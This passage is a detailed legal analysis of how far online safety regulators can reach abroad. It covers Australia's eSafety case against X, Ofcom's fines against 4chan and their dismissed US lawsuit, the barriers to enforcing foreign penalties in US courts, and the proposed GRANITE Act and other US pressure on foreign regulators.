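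X did not win on free speech grounds. It argued that no reasonable person could put the video in the prohibited category. Kennett thought it arguable that the video was not violent enough, but he held that the officer was entitled to decide that it was. He treated the notice as valid for the purposes of the hearing.

eSafety was also right that the geo-block left a gap. The Australian Act treats material as removed only when no user in Australia can reach it, and Kennett took this to include everyone physically in the country, whatever their IP address suggested. But a notice requires only reasonable steps. X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts everywhere, he wrote, and no American law would have stopped it. What he had to decide was whether it was reasonable for Australia to make X do so.

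Kennett concluded that it was not, mainly because of comity, the restraint that courts and states show towards each other's laws and authority. Australian courts presume that Parliament does not intend to govern matters that properly belong to another country unless it makes that intention clear. On eSafety's reading, the commissioner would decide what social media users worldwide could see, including people with no connection to Australia. Kennett accepted that the Act applies to conduct abroad, so X could break Australian law by failing to do something in America. But he found no clear sign that Parliament had also wanted to give the commissioner power over foreign audiences.

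The injunction would not have achieved much either. The video was still available on other websites, and both sides' experts on American law agreed that an American court would not enforce the order. Kennett wrote that courts hesitate to make orders that nobody can enforce, because such orders can bring the law into disrepute.

eSafety dropped the case in a notice dated 5 June 2024, which gave no reasons. There was never a final judgment, and Kennett had ruled only on whether to continue a temporary order. His reasoning also depends on what Parliament had said, so a more explicit statute could produce a different answer in an Australian court. Still, critics describe this episode fairly when they say that eSafety tried to control what the whole world could see. Its purpose was to protect Australians, but it sought an order that would have hidden the posts from hundreds of millions of other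 people to stop a minority of Australians from getting round a geo-block.

### When a foreign site has links with the UK

Ofcom has no equivalent of the order that eSafety wanted. The argument about its reach concerns which sites owe duties to British users in the first place. Under section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a social or search service falls under the Act if it has "links with the United Kingdom", and any one of three things is enough:

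- the service has a significant number of UK users;
- people in the UK are one of its target markets;
- people in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that material on it poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

None of these depends on where the company keeps its staff or servers, and section 204 confirms that the Act covers services provided from abroad. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the EU's Digital Services Act and Australia's Online Safety Act have similarly broad reach. Most of the services covered by the British Act are based overseas, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

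Ofcom's case against 4chan shows how it applies the test. The site hosts message boards for images and text, and its owner is a Delaware company with no establishment in Britain, according to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*. In its *Provisional Decision* (2025), issued before the fines that 4chan is now contesting, Ofcom explained why it found that the site met the first two criteria, either of which would have been enough.

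In assessing how many British users 4chan has, Ofcom relied partly on the site's statements to advertisers that it has more than 20 million visitors a month and that 7% of its users are British. These figures imply about 1.4 million British visitors a month. The analytics firm Similarweb put the number much lower, at between 265,000 and 360,000. Ofcom considered even a British audience in the hundreds of thousands significant. It also found that Britain was a target market because 4chan's advertising page presents the British as its second-largest audience, after Americans.

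The finding on numbers is hard to fault, but the finding on target markets is more debatable. A site that tells advertisers where its readers live has not necessarily done anything to attract those readers. But it is offering to sell advertisers access to them, and Ofcom counts advertising revenue from British users as one sign of a target market.

Smaller sites face more uncertainty because the Act does not define a "significant" number of UK users. Ofcom takes it to mean a number that is material in the context of the service, which need not be large. A forum with 2,000 members might therefore be in scope because 200 of them are in the UK. Ofcom advises that an owner who decides the number is not significant should be able to explain why.

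The harm criterion goes further, because it can cover a site with few British visitors and no interest in getting more. Nigel Farage, leader of Reform UK, told the US Congress that the Act defines links with the UK as presenting a "risk of harm". The actual wording is narrower, requiring a material risk of significant harm. But he identified the weakest part of the test, which comes close to covering a site merely because people in Britain can open it.

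### The claim about 200 American platforms

Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who represents 4chan, has given the best-known figure for how often Ofcom acts against platforms abroad. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) wrote in October that Ofcom had targeted "200-ish American platforms with censorship orders" and that only four, all his clients, had refused.

Ofcom had issued 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses by 26 February 2026, according to its April reply to a query under Britain's freedom of information law (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It had sent none of them through the treaty that Britain and the United States use for criminal investigations.

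The number of American platforms involved could be lower or higher than 197, because one platform can receive several notices and one company can run several services. 4chan had received two notices by June 2025. A round of requests in April 2026 went to more than 30 providers and covered more than 40 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued formal information requests to more than 30 providers*.

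The phrase "censorship orders" is the more misleading part of the claim, because an information notice does not require anyone to remove anything. In its first notice to 4chan, Ofcom asked for the site's written assessment of the risk of illegal content. In the second, it asked how much the site earned worldwide, which Ofcom uses to work out the maximum fine. Under the standards for censorship set out earlier, neither notice counts as even an attempt to order removal.

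Companies that ignore a notice risk a fine, and Taylor Wessing mentions criminal charges with up to two years in prison. Ofcom asks for a risk assessment because the Act obliges the company to have one and to act on it. A company that thinks British law does not apply to it would probably give up much of its case by sending the document.

Most companies that receive a notice seem to comply. Ofcom had issued 232 final notices to companies worldwide by 18 November 2025, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2025). By then it had found three companies in breach of a notice and was looking into six more. Fines for any kind of breach are also uncommon so far. According to an August reply, Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), between April 2025 and June 2026 the regulator fined nine companies that were based abroad or did not say where they were based, for a total of £6.1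 million before any daily charges.

### The sovereignty argument and the reply to it

Byrne's objection does not depend on what the notices ask for. He holds that Ofcom has no authority to send them at all, and his argument has three premises:

1. What the site does is lawful in the country where it operates.
2. The site has no staff, property or servers in Britain.
3. A country's law binds only the people and things inside its territory.

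If all three are true, the site has no legal obligations to Britain, however many British people visit it. *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website* (Byrne, 2025) summarizes this as "The law of the server is the law of the (web)site."

Much of what 4chan does is lawful in the United States. Byrne writes in *The Ofcom Files* that the site operates lawfully there without having to file any regulatory paperwork. But American law permits 4chan to carry lawful posts without requiring it to. As Kennett noted about X, a company in this position can obey both countries' laws at once. The conflict would be much more serious if American law required 4chan to carry posts that British law forbids.

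4chan also invokes the First Amendment. According to Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom replies that the amendment restrains the American government, not foreign bodies. That is correct, so the amendment cannot cancel a duty under British law, but an American court may still refuse to help Ofcom enforce that duty.

The second premise applies to 4chan but not to the companies that matter most in this dispute. Google and Meta have large offices in London, so Byrne's argument would not exempt them even if it were sound. Taylor Wessing warns that a win for 4chan could create a two-tier internet for British users, in which the Act binds big platforms with British ties but not small foreign sites.

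The argument then depends on the third premise, which most governments reject, including the American one. In 2011 federal prosecutors in New York charged Isai Scheinberg, a founder of PokerStars, because the gambling site took bets from Americans, although it was run from the Isle of Man. Under Byrne's rule they would have had no case. His rule would also let any company, including a fraudulent one, choose which country's law applies to it by renting a server there.

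One real advantage of the rule is that every site would have a single law to follow. People anywhere in the world can reach a website unless its owner restricts access. If being reachable were enough to create legal duties, a hobbyist in Texas would need to know the laws of nearly 200 countries, and would be wise to follow the strictest.

Defenders of the Act reply that the operator of a service open to local users accepts local law, much as a foreign company does when it sells toys in British shops. The comparison works well for a site that earns money from British visitors, but poorly for a forum whose owner never thought about Britain and so never accepted its law.

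A better version of the reply does not rely on consent. Britain has an interest in what happens to people in Britain, wherever the cause lies, and it may set conditions for services that affect them substantially. This justifies imposing duties on a site with hundreds of thousands of British users, especially once Ofcom has told the owner about those duties, as it first did with 4chan in March 2025. It is a much weaker justification for imposing duties on a site that a few Britons happen to find. The sovereignty argument therefore fails as a general rule, but it has some force where the British test covers sites with few British users.

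### A geo-blocked site that people still reach by VPN

Suppose an American forum blocks every British IP address, but 5,000 people in Britain keep using it through VPNs. On Byrne's view, the forum has no duties under British law with or without the block. On the other view, the block ought to matter a great deal, because the owner has turned British users away and those who remain have disguised where they are.

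The wording of the Act does not quite follow that logic. It counts anyone in the UK as a UK user, so 5,000 hidden users in Britain could still be a significant number for a small forum. In practice Ofcom is more lenient. It says that sites may choose to block Britain instead of complying, and that it will take a block into account when it decides whether enforcement would make people in Britain any safer. This policy guides Ofcom's priorities but does not exempt sites that block Britain. Ofcom checks that sites keep their blocks in place, and in October 2025 it announced that sites which had restricted British access would stay on its watchlist (Ofcom, 2025).

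Ofcom has some reason to keep checking, because Kiwi Farms, another American forum that sued it, blocked British users at first and later let them back in, according to Taylor Wessing.

Ofcom says a site that blocks Britain must not encourage British users to get round the block, a condition that is harder to defend. Its examples of encouragement include giving information about a VPN or linking to one. If the forum puts up a banner telling British visitors which VPN to install, it is still seeking British users, and Ofcom can fairly treat the block as a sham. But a general page on how VPNs protect privacy is useful to readers everywhere, and VPNs are legal in Britain. If Ofcom counted such a page against the forum, it would be regulating what an American site tells its American readers.

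In the Wakeley case, Kennett also considered people who use VPNs to get around geo-blocks. He counted Australians with VPNs as users in Australia, but he would not make X hide the posts worldwide to stop them from seeing the posts. Geo-blocking is therefore a workable compromise between countries, because each can apply its own rules at home if it accepts that some people will get around the block. It is worse for people inside the country, who lose access to whatever is blocked. X's geo-block in Australia covered 65 posts, but a forum that blocks Britain cuts British readers off from everything on it.

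Even Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan at home, but he denies that 4chan has to help. Ofcom could seek a court order to block the site without that help, an option that its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) mentions. Both sides therefore agree that Britain may block a foreign site, but disagree about who should block it. For the site's British readers, one advantage of a court order over a block that the owner imposes out of caution is that Ofcom has to justify the order to a judge.

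## Whether American courts will stop or enforce a foreign regulator's orders

Ofcom has so far tried to make 4chan comply by fining it a total of £546,000, which 4chan refuses to pay. 4chan asked an American court to stop Ofcom, but in September 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case because of sovereign immunity, the rule that a foreign state and its agencies cannot normally be sued in another country's courts. Ofcom has not yet asked an American court to make 4chan pay, and it would very probably lose if it did.

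### How the fines reached £546,000

Ofcom sent 4chan two information notices. The first, sent on 14 April 2025, asked for 4chan's risk assessment and, by 4chan's account, warned that ignoring the notice could lead to prison. The second asked for revenue figures. 4chan supplied neither, and on 12 August Ofcom sent a provisional decision that threatened a fine of £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan replied that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom had not served its papers properly, according to the court's summary of the facts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

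Ofcom confirmed the fine in October 2025, and the daily charge reached its maximum. Much larger fines followed in March 2026. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, gives the amounts:

| When | What Ofcom penalised | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Failing to supply the information it had asked for | £20,000 |
| After October 2025 | Continuing not to supply it | £6,000 |
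| March 2026 | Having no age checks to keep children from pornography | £450,000 |
| March 2026 | Failings over the assessment of illegal content | £50,000 |
| March 2026 | Failings over information in the terms of service | £20,000 |

The first two of these fines are for not answering Ofcom, and more than four-fifths of the total concerns age checks for pornography. None is for keeping a particular post up. All are much smaller than the £18 million Ofcom could have imposed, but 4chan rejects them regardless of size because it denies that Ofcom may fine it at all.

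### What 4chan and Kiwi Farms asked for

On 27 August 2025, before Ofcom had confirmed any fine, 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in the federal district court in Washington. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that nobody could enforce the Online Safety Act against them, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). They also asked for permanent injunctions.

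In their complaint, the two companies argued that Ofcom was restricting speech that the First Amendment protects, that its demands for documents were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment, and that making a company report on its own failings breached the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. They also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which online services generally aren't liable for what their users post. Taylor Wessing adds the objection that Ofcom should have sent some of its documents through the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with criminal investigations.

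These claims vary in strength. The Fifth Amendment claim is weak because the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. The Fourth Amendment claim is hard to win because American agencies routinely demand company records without a warrant, within limits. Section 230 would be a good defense against a fine for hosting a user's post, but it applies poorly to a fine for not answering a regulator's letter.

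4chan's most serious claim is under the First Amendment, even though the amendment does not bind Ofcom. 4chan's best response to this difficulty is that an American court is part of the American state, so a court order making 4chan pay for its speech would be an American restriction on speech, even if Ofcom initiated it. That argument works when Ofcom asks an American court to enforce its orders, but much less well when 4chan sues first.

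Before 4chan, other companies had asked American courts to reject foreign orders that nobody had yet tried to enforce there. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo asked a court in California to declare the order unenforceable and won in 2001, but an appeals court threw the case out in 2006. Some of the judges thought the dispute was premature because nobody had tried to enforce the French order in America, and others thought the court had no power over the French groups that had brought the original case. In 2017, after a Canadian company obtained an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, a federal judge in California relied on Section 230 to block its enforcement in the United States. Yahoo and Google both faced private bodies, whereas 4chan faced a government agency, which made a further defence available.

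### Why Ofcom was immune

Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case because it was "a foreign state entity" with immunity, as quoted in MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025). As fallbacks, it argued that comity counted against an American ruling on its work and that Washington was the wrong venue, and it disputed whether Kiwi Farms had suffered an injury that entitled it to sue, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*.

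The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 governs such cases. It bars suits against foreign states in American courts, except in the circumstances it lists. A judge must therefore decide whether the defendant counts as part of a foreign state and, if so, whether an exception applies.

On the first point, Judge Rudolph Contreras concluded that Ofcom was close enough to the British state for the Act to protect it. This could seem doubtful because Ofcom is a separate legal body that makes its own decisions about companies, and industry pays for much of its work. But the Act covers a state's "agencies and instrumentalities" as well as its ministries, and a body can carry out public functions without taking instructions from a minister.

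4chan and Kiwi Farms relied on the exception for commercial activity, which lets people sue a foreign government over deals that a private company could also make, such as buying wheat or borrowing money. Under the Act, judges must consider the nature of what the government did and ignore its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over bonds that Argentina had issued to stabilise its currency, because private companies issue bonds too. But a private company can't fine another company or threaten its staff with prison. Contreras found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator and that the exception did not apply.

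The two companies told Contreras that letting Ofcom make demands in the United States while remaining beyond the reach of American courts would stretch the immunity law "to the point of untenability". He answered that Congress had made that choice and could change it, within the limits of the Constitution.

### What the judge left open

Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. He wrote that the two companies had failed because they were treating American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He was contrasting a lawsuit to stop the regulator before it had asked an American court for anything with a defence that 4chan might raise if Ofcom came to an American court to collect.

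The judge did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights or whether it could collect its fines in the United States. He pointed out that the companies could challenge Ofcom in Britain or wait and defend themselves at home. Ofcom welcomed the dismissal and said it could carry on with its duties under British law.

So the court neither endorsed the Online Safety Act nor found that it breaks American law. Byrne, who represents 4chan, comes close to claiming the latter when he treats Judge Contreras's remarks on enforcement as a preliminary verdict. But Contreras made those remarks in passing, and they bind no other court. He also hedged them, writing that if the companies were right about their constitutional claims, American courts "generally" refuse to enforce judgments that violate the Constitution.

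The companies normally had 30 days to appeal. On 20 October, after that period had ended, Byrne described the case as over for all practical purposes, and no appeal has been reported. He has little reason to want one, because an appeal court might confirm the immunity ruling for every future case in Washington, and the judge's remarks about enforcement already suit his client.

### What would happen if Ofcom tried to collect

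To collect from 4chan, Ofcom would first have to turn its fine into a British court judgment and then find something 4chan owns. The company says it has no presence or infrastructure outside the United States, so Ofcom would need an American court to recognise the judgment before anyone could seize a bank account. Recognition is mostly a matter of state law, and states often grant it readily. For example, if a British supplier wins a contract dispute in London against a customer in Delaware, an American court will usually make the customer pay.

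Most states, including Delaware, where 4chan is incorporated, have adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and other penalties. To collect a fine, Ofcom would have to rely on older case law, which is no more favourable. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court held that the test for a penalty is whether the law punishes an offence against the public or compensates a person who has been harmed. Ofcom's fines punish breaches of public duties, and the money goes to the Treasury, so they look like penalties under this test.

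Ofcom also would not gain much by first obtaining a British judgment and presenting the fine as a debt. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), Wisconsin had already won a judgment for a statutory penalty, but the Supreme Court examined the underlying claim and refused to enforce the judgment.

Contreras put this more cautiously, writing that American courts are "not necessarily required" to enforce such judgments. According to Byrne, neither side had raised the point. But it is the strongest obstacle Ofcom faces, and it doesn't depend on free speech. It would also apply to a British fine for selling unsafe toys, or for guarding an AI model badly, if the company had nothing in Britain to seize. English courts follow the same rule and would not simply collect an American agency's fines, so Britain has little basis for complaining that American judges are treating Ofcom with special hostility.

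4chan would also have a free speech defence, for which Contreras cited *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff* (1995). Vladimir Telnikoff, a Russian émigré in London, had written a newspaper article about the staffing of the BBC's Russian service. Vladimir Matusevitch replied with a letter to the editor that accused him of racist views. Telnikoff sued for libel in England and won £240,000. When he tried to collect from Matusevitch in the United States, a federal judge refused to enforce the judgment, because English libel law at the time protected speakers much less than the First Amendment did. In England, for instance, the defendant had to prove that a damaging statement was true.

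The Matusevitch case helps 4chan but doesn't settle the matter. The English court held Matusevitch liable for what he wrote in a letter, whereas Ofcom fined 4chan for failing to meet its duties as a site operator. An American judge would have to ask whether American law would tolerate each of those duties, and the answer might well differ from one duty to another.

The largest fine, which concerns age checks, may be the hardest for 4chan to attack on this ground. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so a judge could not simply assume that such checks offend American values. 4chan would reply that the Texas law covers only sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and that most of its boards are about other things.

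The smaller fine over the risk assessment is easier to challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a Californian law probably violated the First Amendment by making companies report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court reasoned that this forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject and to act as censors for the state. Britain requires something similar, though the assessment in 4chan's case concerns illegal content, which the American court did not consider. Byrne's statement that 4chan's constitutional arguments "are correct" is therefore too sweeping. 4chan would probably win, but in large part because of the rule on penalties.

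### Why the SPEECH Act doesn't cover Ofcom's fines

Congress has already passed one law against foreign judgments that restrict speech. In the 2000s, rich claimants were suing American writers in London, where libel cases were easier to win. Rachel Ehrenfeld, a writer in New York, lost one such case to a Saudi businessman over a book that had reached England in only 23 copies. Congress responded with the SPEECH Act of 2010. It forbids American courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech at least as well as American law does, or the writer would have lost in America too. The losing party can also ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable.

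4chan said in its complaint that Ofcom's threats and fines "constitute foreign judgments that would restrict speech", according to 404 Media's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over its Age Verification Law*. That language recalls the SPEECH Act, but the Act doesn't apply to these fines. It covers only final judgments of foreign courts, and Ofcom isn't a court. The judgment must also come from a claim for defamation or something similar, such as a claim that false words harmed somebody's reputation, and a penalty for having no age checks doesn't come from such a claim. Turning the fines into a British court judgment would fix only the first problem.

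### The fines that nobody has paid

Other companies besides 4chan have refused to pay Ofcom's fines. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, and that two of the providers had paid. Two weeks later, on 20 October 2026, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a committee of MPs, and the political website Guido Fawkes reported that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) and others repeated this figure, which confuses the number of fines with the number of companies fined.

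By the corrected figures, the 31 fines came to more than £7 million and the two providers had paid £135,000, so Ofcom had still collected less than 2% of the money.

Griffiths explains the record by the kind of company Ofcom has pursued. Most of its early cases concerned small services that posed particular dangers, and the vast majority of those are based overseas. Some have registered in places that disclose little about who owns a company, so Ofcom may need foreign police forces and private investigators to find a person to sue or an account to seize. Collection is fairly simple when a company has property in Britain, because Ofcom can get a judgment from a British court and send in bailiffs. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay, which is plausible, but the figures so far come mostly from small foreign sites and can't confirm it.

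Fines can also work without anyone paying them. Guido Fawkes reported that four of the nine non-payers had geo-blocked Britain and that three were running as before. Ofcom has therefore kept British users without VPNs off the four sites, but has achieved nothing with those three. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator's success was "not just fines or keeping score", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He wants to judge it by whether companies change their behaviour. That standard is reasonable, but a regulator that collects almost nothing will find it harder to make the next small site take a threat seriously.

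Dawes told the same hearing that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, there would come a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne calls this an admission of defeat. Dawes conceded that Ofcom may be unable to collect some debts, as has been obvious for some time with 4chan's, but she didn't concede that British law does not apply to 4chan. Ofcom can still act against the site in the UK.

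### What Ofcom can still do inside Britain

Because 4chan has not blocked British visitors, Ofcom could ask a British court for what it calls business disruption measures, which are orders that would cut the site off from payment firms, advertisers or internet providers. No American court has a say, because the people who must obey the orders are in Britain. Byrne says that 4chan has "already priced that in" and considers it worth accepting. British readers would lose access unless they used a VPN, but Americans could still use the site.

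Griffiths describes several gaps in these powers, along with changes that Parliament might make:

- A court can make an order only while a site is breaking its duties. A site that blocks Britain or goes offline escapes, even if it could return within the hour. Ofcom would like to be able to apply in advance.
- Ofcom can't obtain an order just because a company hasn't paid. A site can run up a large fine, block Britain and owe the money for ever. Ofcom suggests making non-payment a sufficient reason.
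- For an urgent interim order, Ofcom must show that a breach is likely, which takes nearly as much evidence as a full case. Ofcom would prefer to show only grounds for suspicion, together with urgency and a risk of serious harm.
- A blocked site can reappear at a new address. Ofcom wants the law to say clearly that an order can extend to copies of the site without another trip to court.

The change on unpaid fines is the easiest to defend, because a fine hardly works as a penalty if a company can ignore it without consequence. Advance orders are more troubling. Ofcom tells foreign sites that they may block British users instead of complying, so it would be odd to seek a court order against a site for doing so. A fair version would require evidence that the site was likely to lift the block.

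Byrne says that Ofcom wants "more or less unilateral" powers to block foreign websites before it has started an enforcement process. This is inaccurate about the interim orders, which already exist and which a judge would still have to approve under Ofcom's proposal, though on weaker evidence. But Griffiths also suggests a separate power that is closer to Byrne's description. Because going through a court is slow, Ofcom could itself require a provider to take temporary action in urgent cases. He says that this power would need limits and safeguards but doesn't specify them. Smith argues that a law that leaves so much for the regulator to decide must also include safeguards on the regulator. A power to act first and justify it later would weaken Britain's best answer to the censorship charge, which is that Ofcom cannot block a site on its own authority.

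### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Contreras said that Congress could change the immunity law, and two bills would do so. The better known is the GRANITE Act (Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion), which has House and Senate versions, and the other is the HOMEFRONT Act, a House bill. According to Byrne, either would remove sovereign immunity from foreign agencies that enforce censorship laws, so the Americans they target could sue them in federal court. Byrne is a main source on the 4chan case and also campaigns for GRANITE. The bill benefits if readers believe American law leaves his clients exposed, though he says in the same article that Ofcom cannot enforce its law in America.

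The first of GRANITE's two main parts would bar state and federal courts in the US from recognising or enforcing any foreign judgment, fine, order or demand that rests on a foreign censorship law, as the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) explains. This goes well beyond the SPEECH Act because it covers regulators' fines and letters as well as court judgments, and is not limited to defamation.

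The second part would give companies the sword that Contreras said 4chan did not have, by letting them sue Ofcom as soon as they receive a demand and ask for a ruling that it is unenforceable in the United States. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, on a Swedish digital rights site, writes that the bill gives no right to damages or to seize a foreign government's property. That is much milder than Byrne's talk of holding foreign agencies accountable for their actions. If Ofcom lost, it could face only a declaration against it and its own legal fees. Inserra (2026), in *The GRANITE Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the narrow relief as a merit and calls it "targeted".

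The GRANITE bill might not change enforcement much, since American courts would probably refuse to collect Ofcom's fines anyway, for the reasons already given. Reason's *Foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans online* (2026) says in its headline that a bill "would ensure" that such demands are unenforceable, and the value lies mostly in that certainty. Suppose the owner of a small forum with no legal department gets a letter threatening an £18 million fine. At present, a lawyer can tell her only that an American court would probably protect her if Ofcom tried to collect. Under GRANITE, she could find out straight away whether she was protected, or cite the statute and ignore the letter. That would be a real gain for speech if she would otherwise have closed the forum out of fear.

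The bill can't protect her in Britain. Ignoring an information notice is a crime there, whatever an American judge declares, and someone who fears prosecution may have to stay away from the country. Ofcom could also still ask a British court to block her site.

The bill would help the largest companies least. Most big social networks have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, and Alexandersson points out that European authorities could still enforce their decisions against them. British authorities could likewise enforce theirs against property in Britain. He also doubts that the bill would affect companies that change their rules worldwide to keep access to the European market. A company that earns billions of pounds in Britain will generally obey British law to keep that revenue.

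The main objection is that other countries might retaliate. The United States regulates foreigners at least as energetically as Britain does. In 2019 the US Treasury obtained $639 million from Standard Chartered, a British bank, in a settlement over dealings with Iran and other countries under sanctions. If Congress lets Americans sue Ofcom for applying British law to them, Britain could let its banks sue the Treasury for enforcing American sanctions against them. Section 15 of Britain's State Immunity Act 1978 already lets ministers reduce a country's immunity in British courts if that country gives Britain less immunity than it receives.

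President Obama made this argument in 2016 when he vetoed a bill that let families of the victims of the September 11 attacks sue Saudi Arabia. He warned that other countries would respond by allowing suits against the United States. Congress overrode the veto, and allied governments did not respond that way. Iran did, after earlier American laws had exposed it to suits over terrorism, and its courts have since issued large judgments against the United States. The risk from a friendly country is therefore easy to exaggerate. But more countries would have a reason to copy GRANITE than to copy the 2016 law, because almost every government regulates foreign companies, while terrorism suits affect only a few states.

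Customary international law also lets states be sued in one another's courts over commercial dealings, but not over acts that only a government can perform, such as fining a company. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Italy had broken this rule by letting people sue Germany over Nazi war crimes. If immunity covers war crimes, it is hard to see why it would not cover a demand for a risk assessment. American courts would still follow the statute, but the United States would probably be breaching a rule that protects its own agencies abroad.

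Supporters of the bill can reply that Britain has done something similar. In the 1970s American courts were awarding triple damages against foreign companies in competition cases, which Parliament regarded as overreach. Its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 forbids British courts to enforce such awards, and lets a British company that has already paid one sue to recover the part that went beyond compensation. The Act is a strong precedent for GRANITE's bar on enforcing foreign orders. It is a weaker precedent for GRANITE's right to sue foreign regulators, because claims under the British law are against whoever won the damages, normally a private business, and the Act did not strip American agencies of their immunity.

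The bill's shield would mostly confirm what American courts already do, and it would do little diplomatic harm. The right to sue would add speed and certainty for small sites, but it would also bring nearly all of the risk of retaliation. Congress could avoid most of that risk by passing the shield alone.

Both bills were before Congress in October 2026, and in mid-November Inserra was still arguing for GRANITE. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Even if GRANITE passes, companies with money and staff in Britain will have to contest Ofcom's decisions in British courts, as Meta has done, or persuade the US government to put pressure on Britain.

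## How US officials turned the complaint into pressure

Since early 2025, US officials have used existing powers against foreign online safety laws, without waiting for the GRANITE or HOMEFRONT bills. Not all of these actions are sanctions. Some are only criticism, and others are investigations, in which officials ask for documents or testimony. Sanctions take something away from a particular person or company, such as permission to enter the United States. Trade leverage ties a country's online rules to tariffs or to a deal the country wants.

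| Date | US action | Kind | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | President Trump tells trade officials to examine whether British and EU rules make American companies moderate speech | Trade leverage | Presidential memorandum; tariffs could follow under the Trade Act 1974 |
| February 2025 | The House Judiciary Committee subpoenas technology companies | Investigation | Congress's power to gather information for lawmaking |
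| May 2025 | The State Department announces a visa policy against foreign "censorship" | Sanction | Immigration and Nationality Act |
| July 2025 | The State Department revokes the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court judge and his allies on the court | Sanction | Immigration and Nationality Act |
| August 2025 | The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns 13 companies | Threatened sanction, against the companies | Section 5 of the FTC Act |
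| September 2025 | The committee holds a hearing on British and EU law | Investigation | As for the subpoenas |
| November 2025 | The committee asks Julie Inman Grant to testify | Investigation | A request, without a subpoena |
| December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans | Sanction | Immigration and Nationality Act |
| December 2025 | Washington pauses a technology deal with Britain | Trade leverage | None needed, as the deal was not binding |
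| January 2026 | Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers warns Britain against blocking X | Criticism, with a hint of retaliation | None |
| June 2026 | The US Embassy in London objects to a ban on under-16s | Criticism | None |
| September 2026 | The White House and the US Embassy in Canberra object to an Australian bill | Criticism, with a hint of trade action | None |

### The House Judiciary Committee and Julie Inman Grant

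The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Ohio Republican Jim Jordan, has no power over foreign regulators, so it began with the companies. In February 2025 it subpoenaed large technology firms for information about foreign censorship of American speech. The committee cannot make Ofcom release its letters to Google, but it can get Google's copies. A regulator that writes to an American company now has to assume that Jordan's staff may read and publish the letter.

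eSafety came under attack that June, in a staff report on an advertisers' group called GARM. Jordan's staff argued that foreign governments were passing laws to restrict online speech, and they questioned Inman Grant's activities in particular, according to Capital Brief's *US report accuses Australia of 'blocking online speech' on X*.

The committee turned to Britain on 3 September 2025. House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2025) describes a hearing on the danger that the Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act pose to Americans' right to speak online. Farage testified, along with a barrister from the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom International, the president of an app developers' trade association, and David Kaye, a law professor and former United Nations expert on freedom of expression. The hearing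 also covered British and EU competition laws, which have little to do with speech but cost the largest American companies money.

Jordan wrote to Inman Grant on 18 November 2025 and asked her to testify within two weeks. He called her "a zealot for global takedowns", Sky News' *eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant called to testify before US Congress* (2025) reported. In the letter, which appears in the eSafety Commissioner's *Log 194 Document Set* (2026), he requests a transcribed interview and objects to her "claim of extraterritorial jurisdiction to censor speech outside of Australia" and to her work with American universities. She had recently spoken at an event at Stanford. He also complained that her enforcement "imposes obligations on American companies", according to the BBC's *US congress calls Australia's internet regulator to testify*.

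The Wakeley case gives the complaint about extraterritorial censorship a real basis, though an Australian judge had stopped that attempt at worldwide removal 18 months before Jordan wrote. The complaint about obligations is true but rather weak, because nearly every country imposes obligations on foreign companies that do business there.

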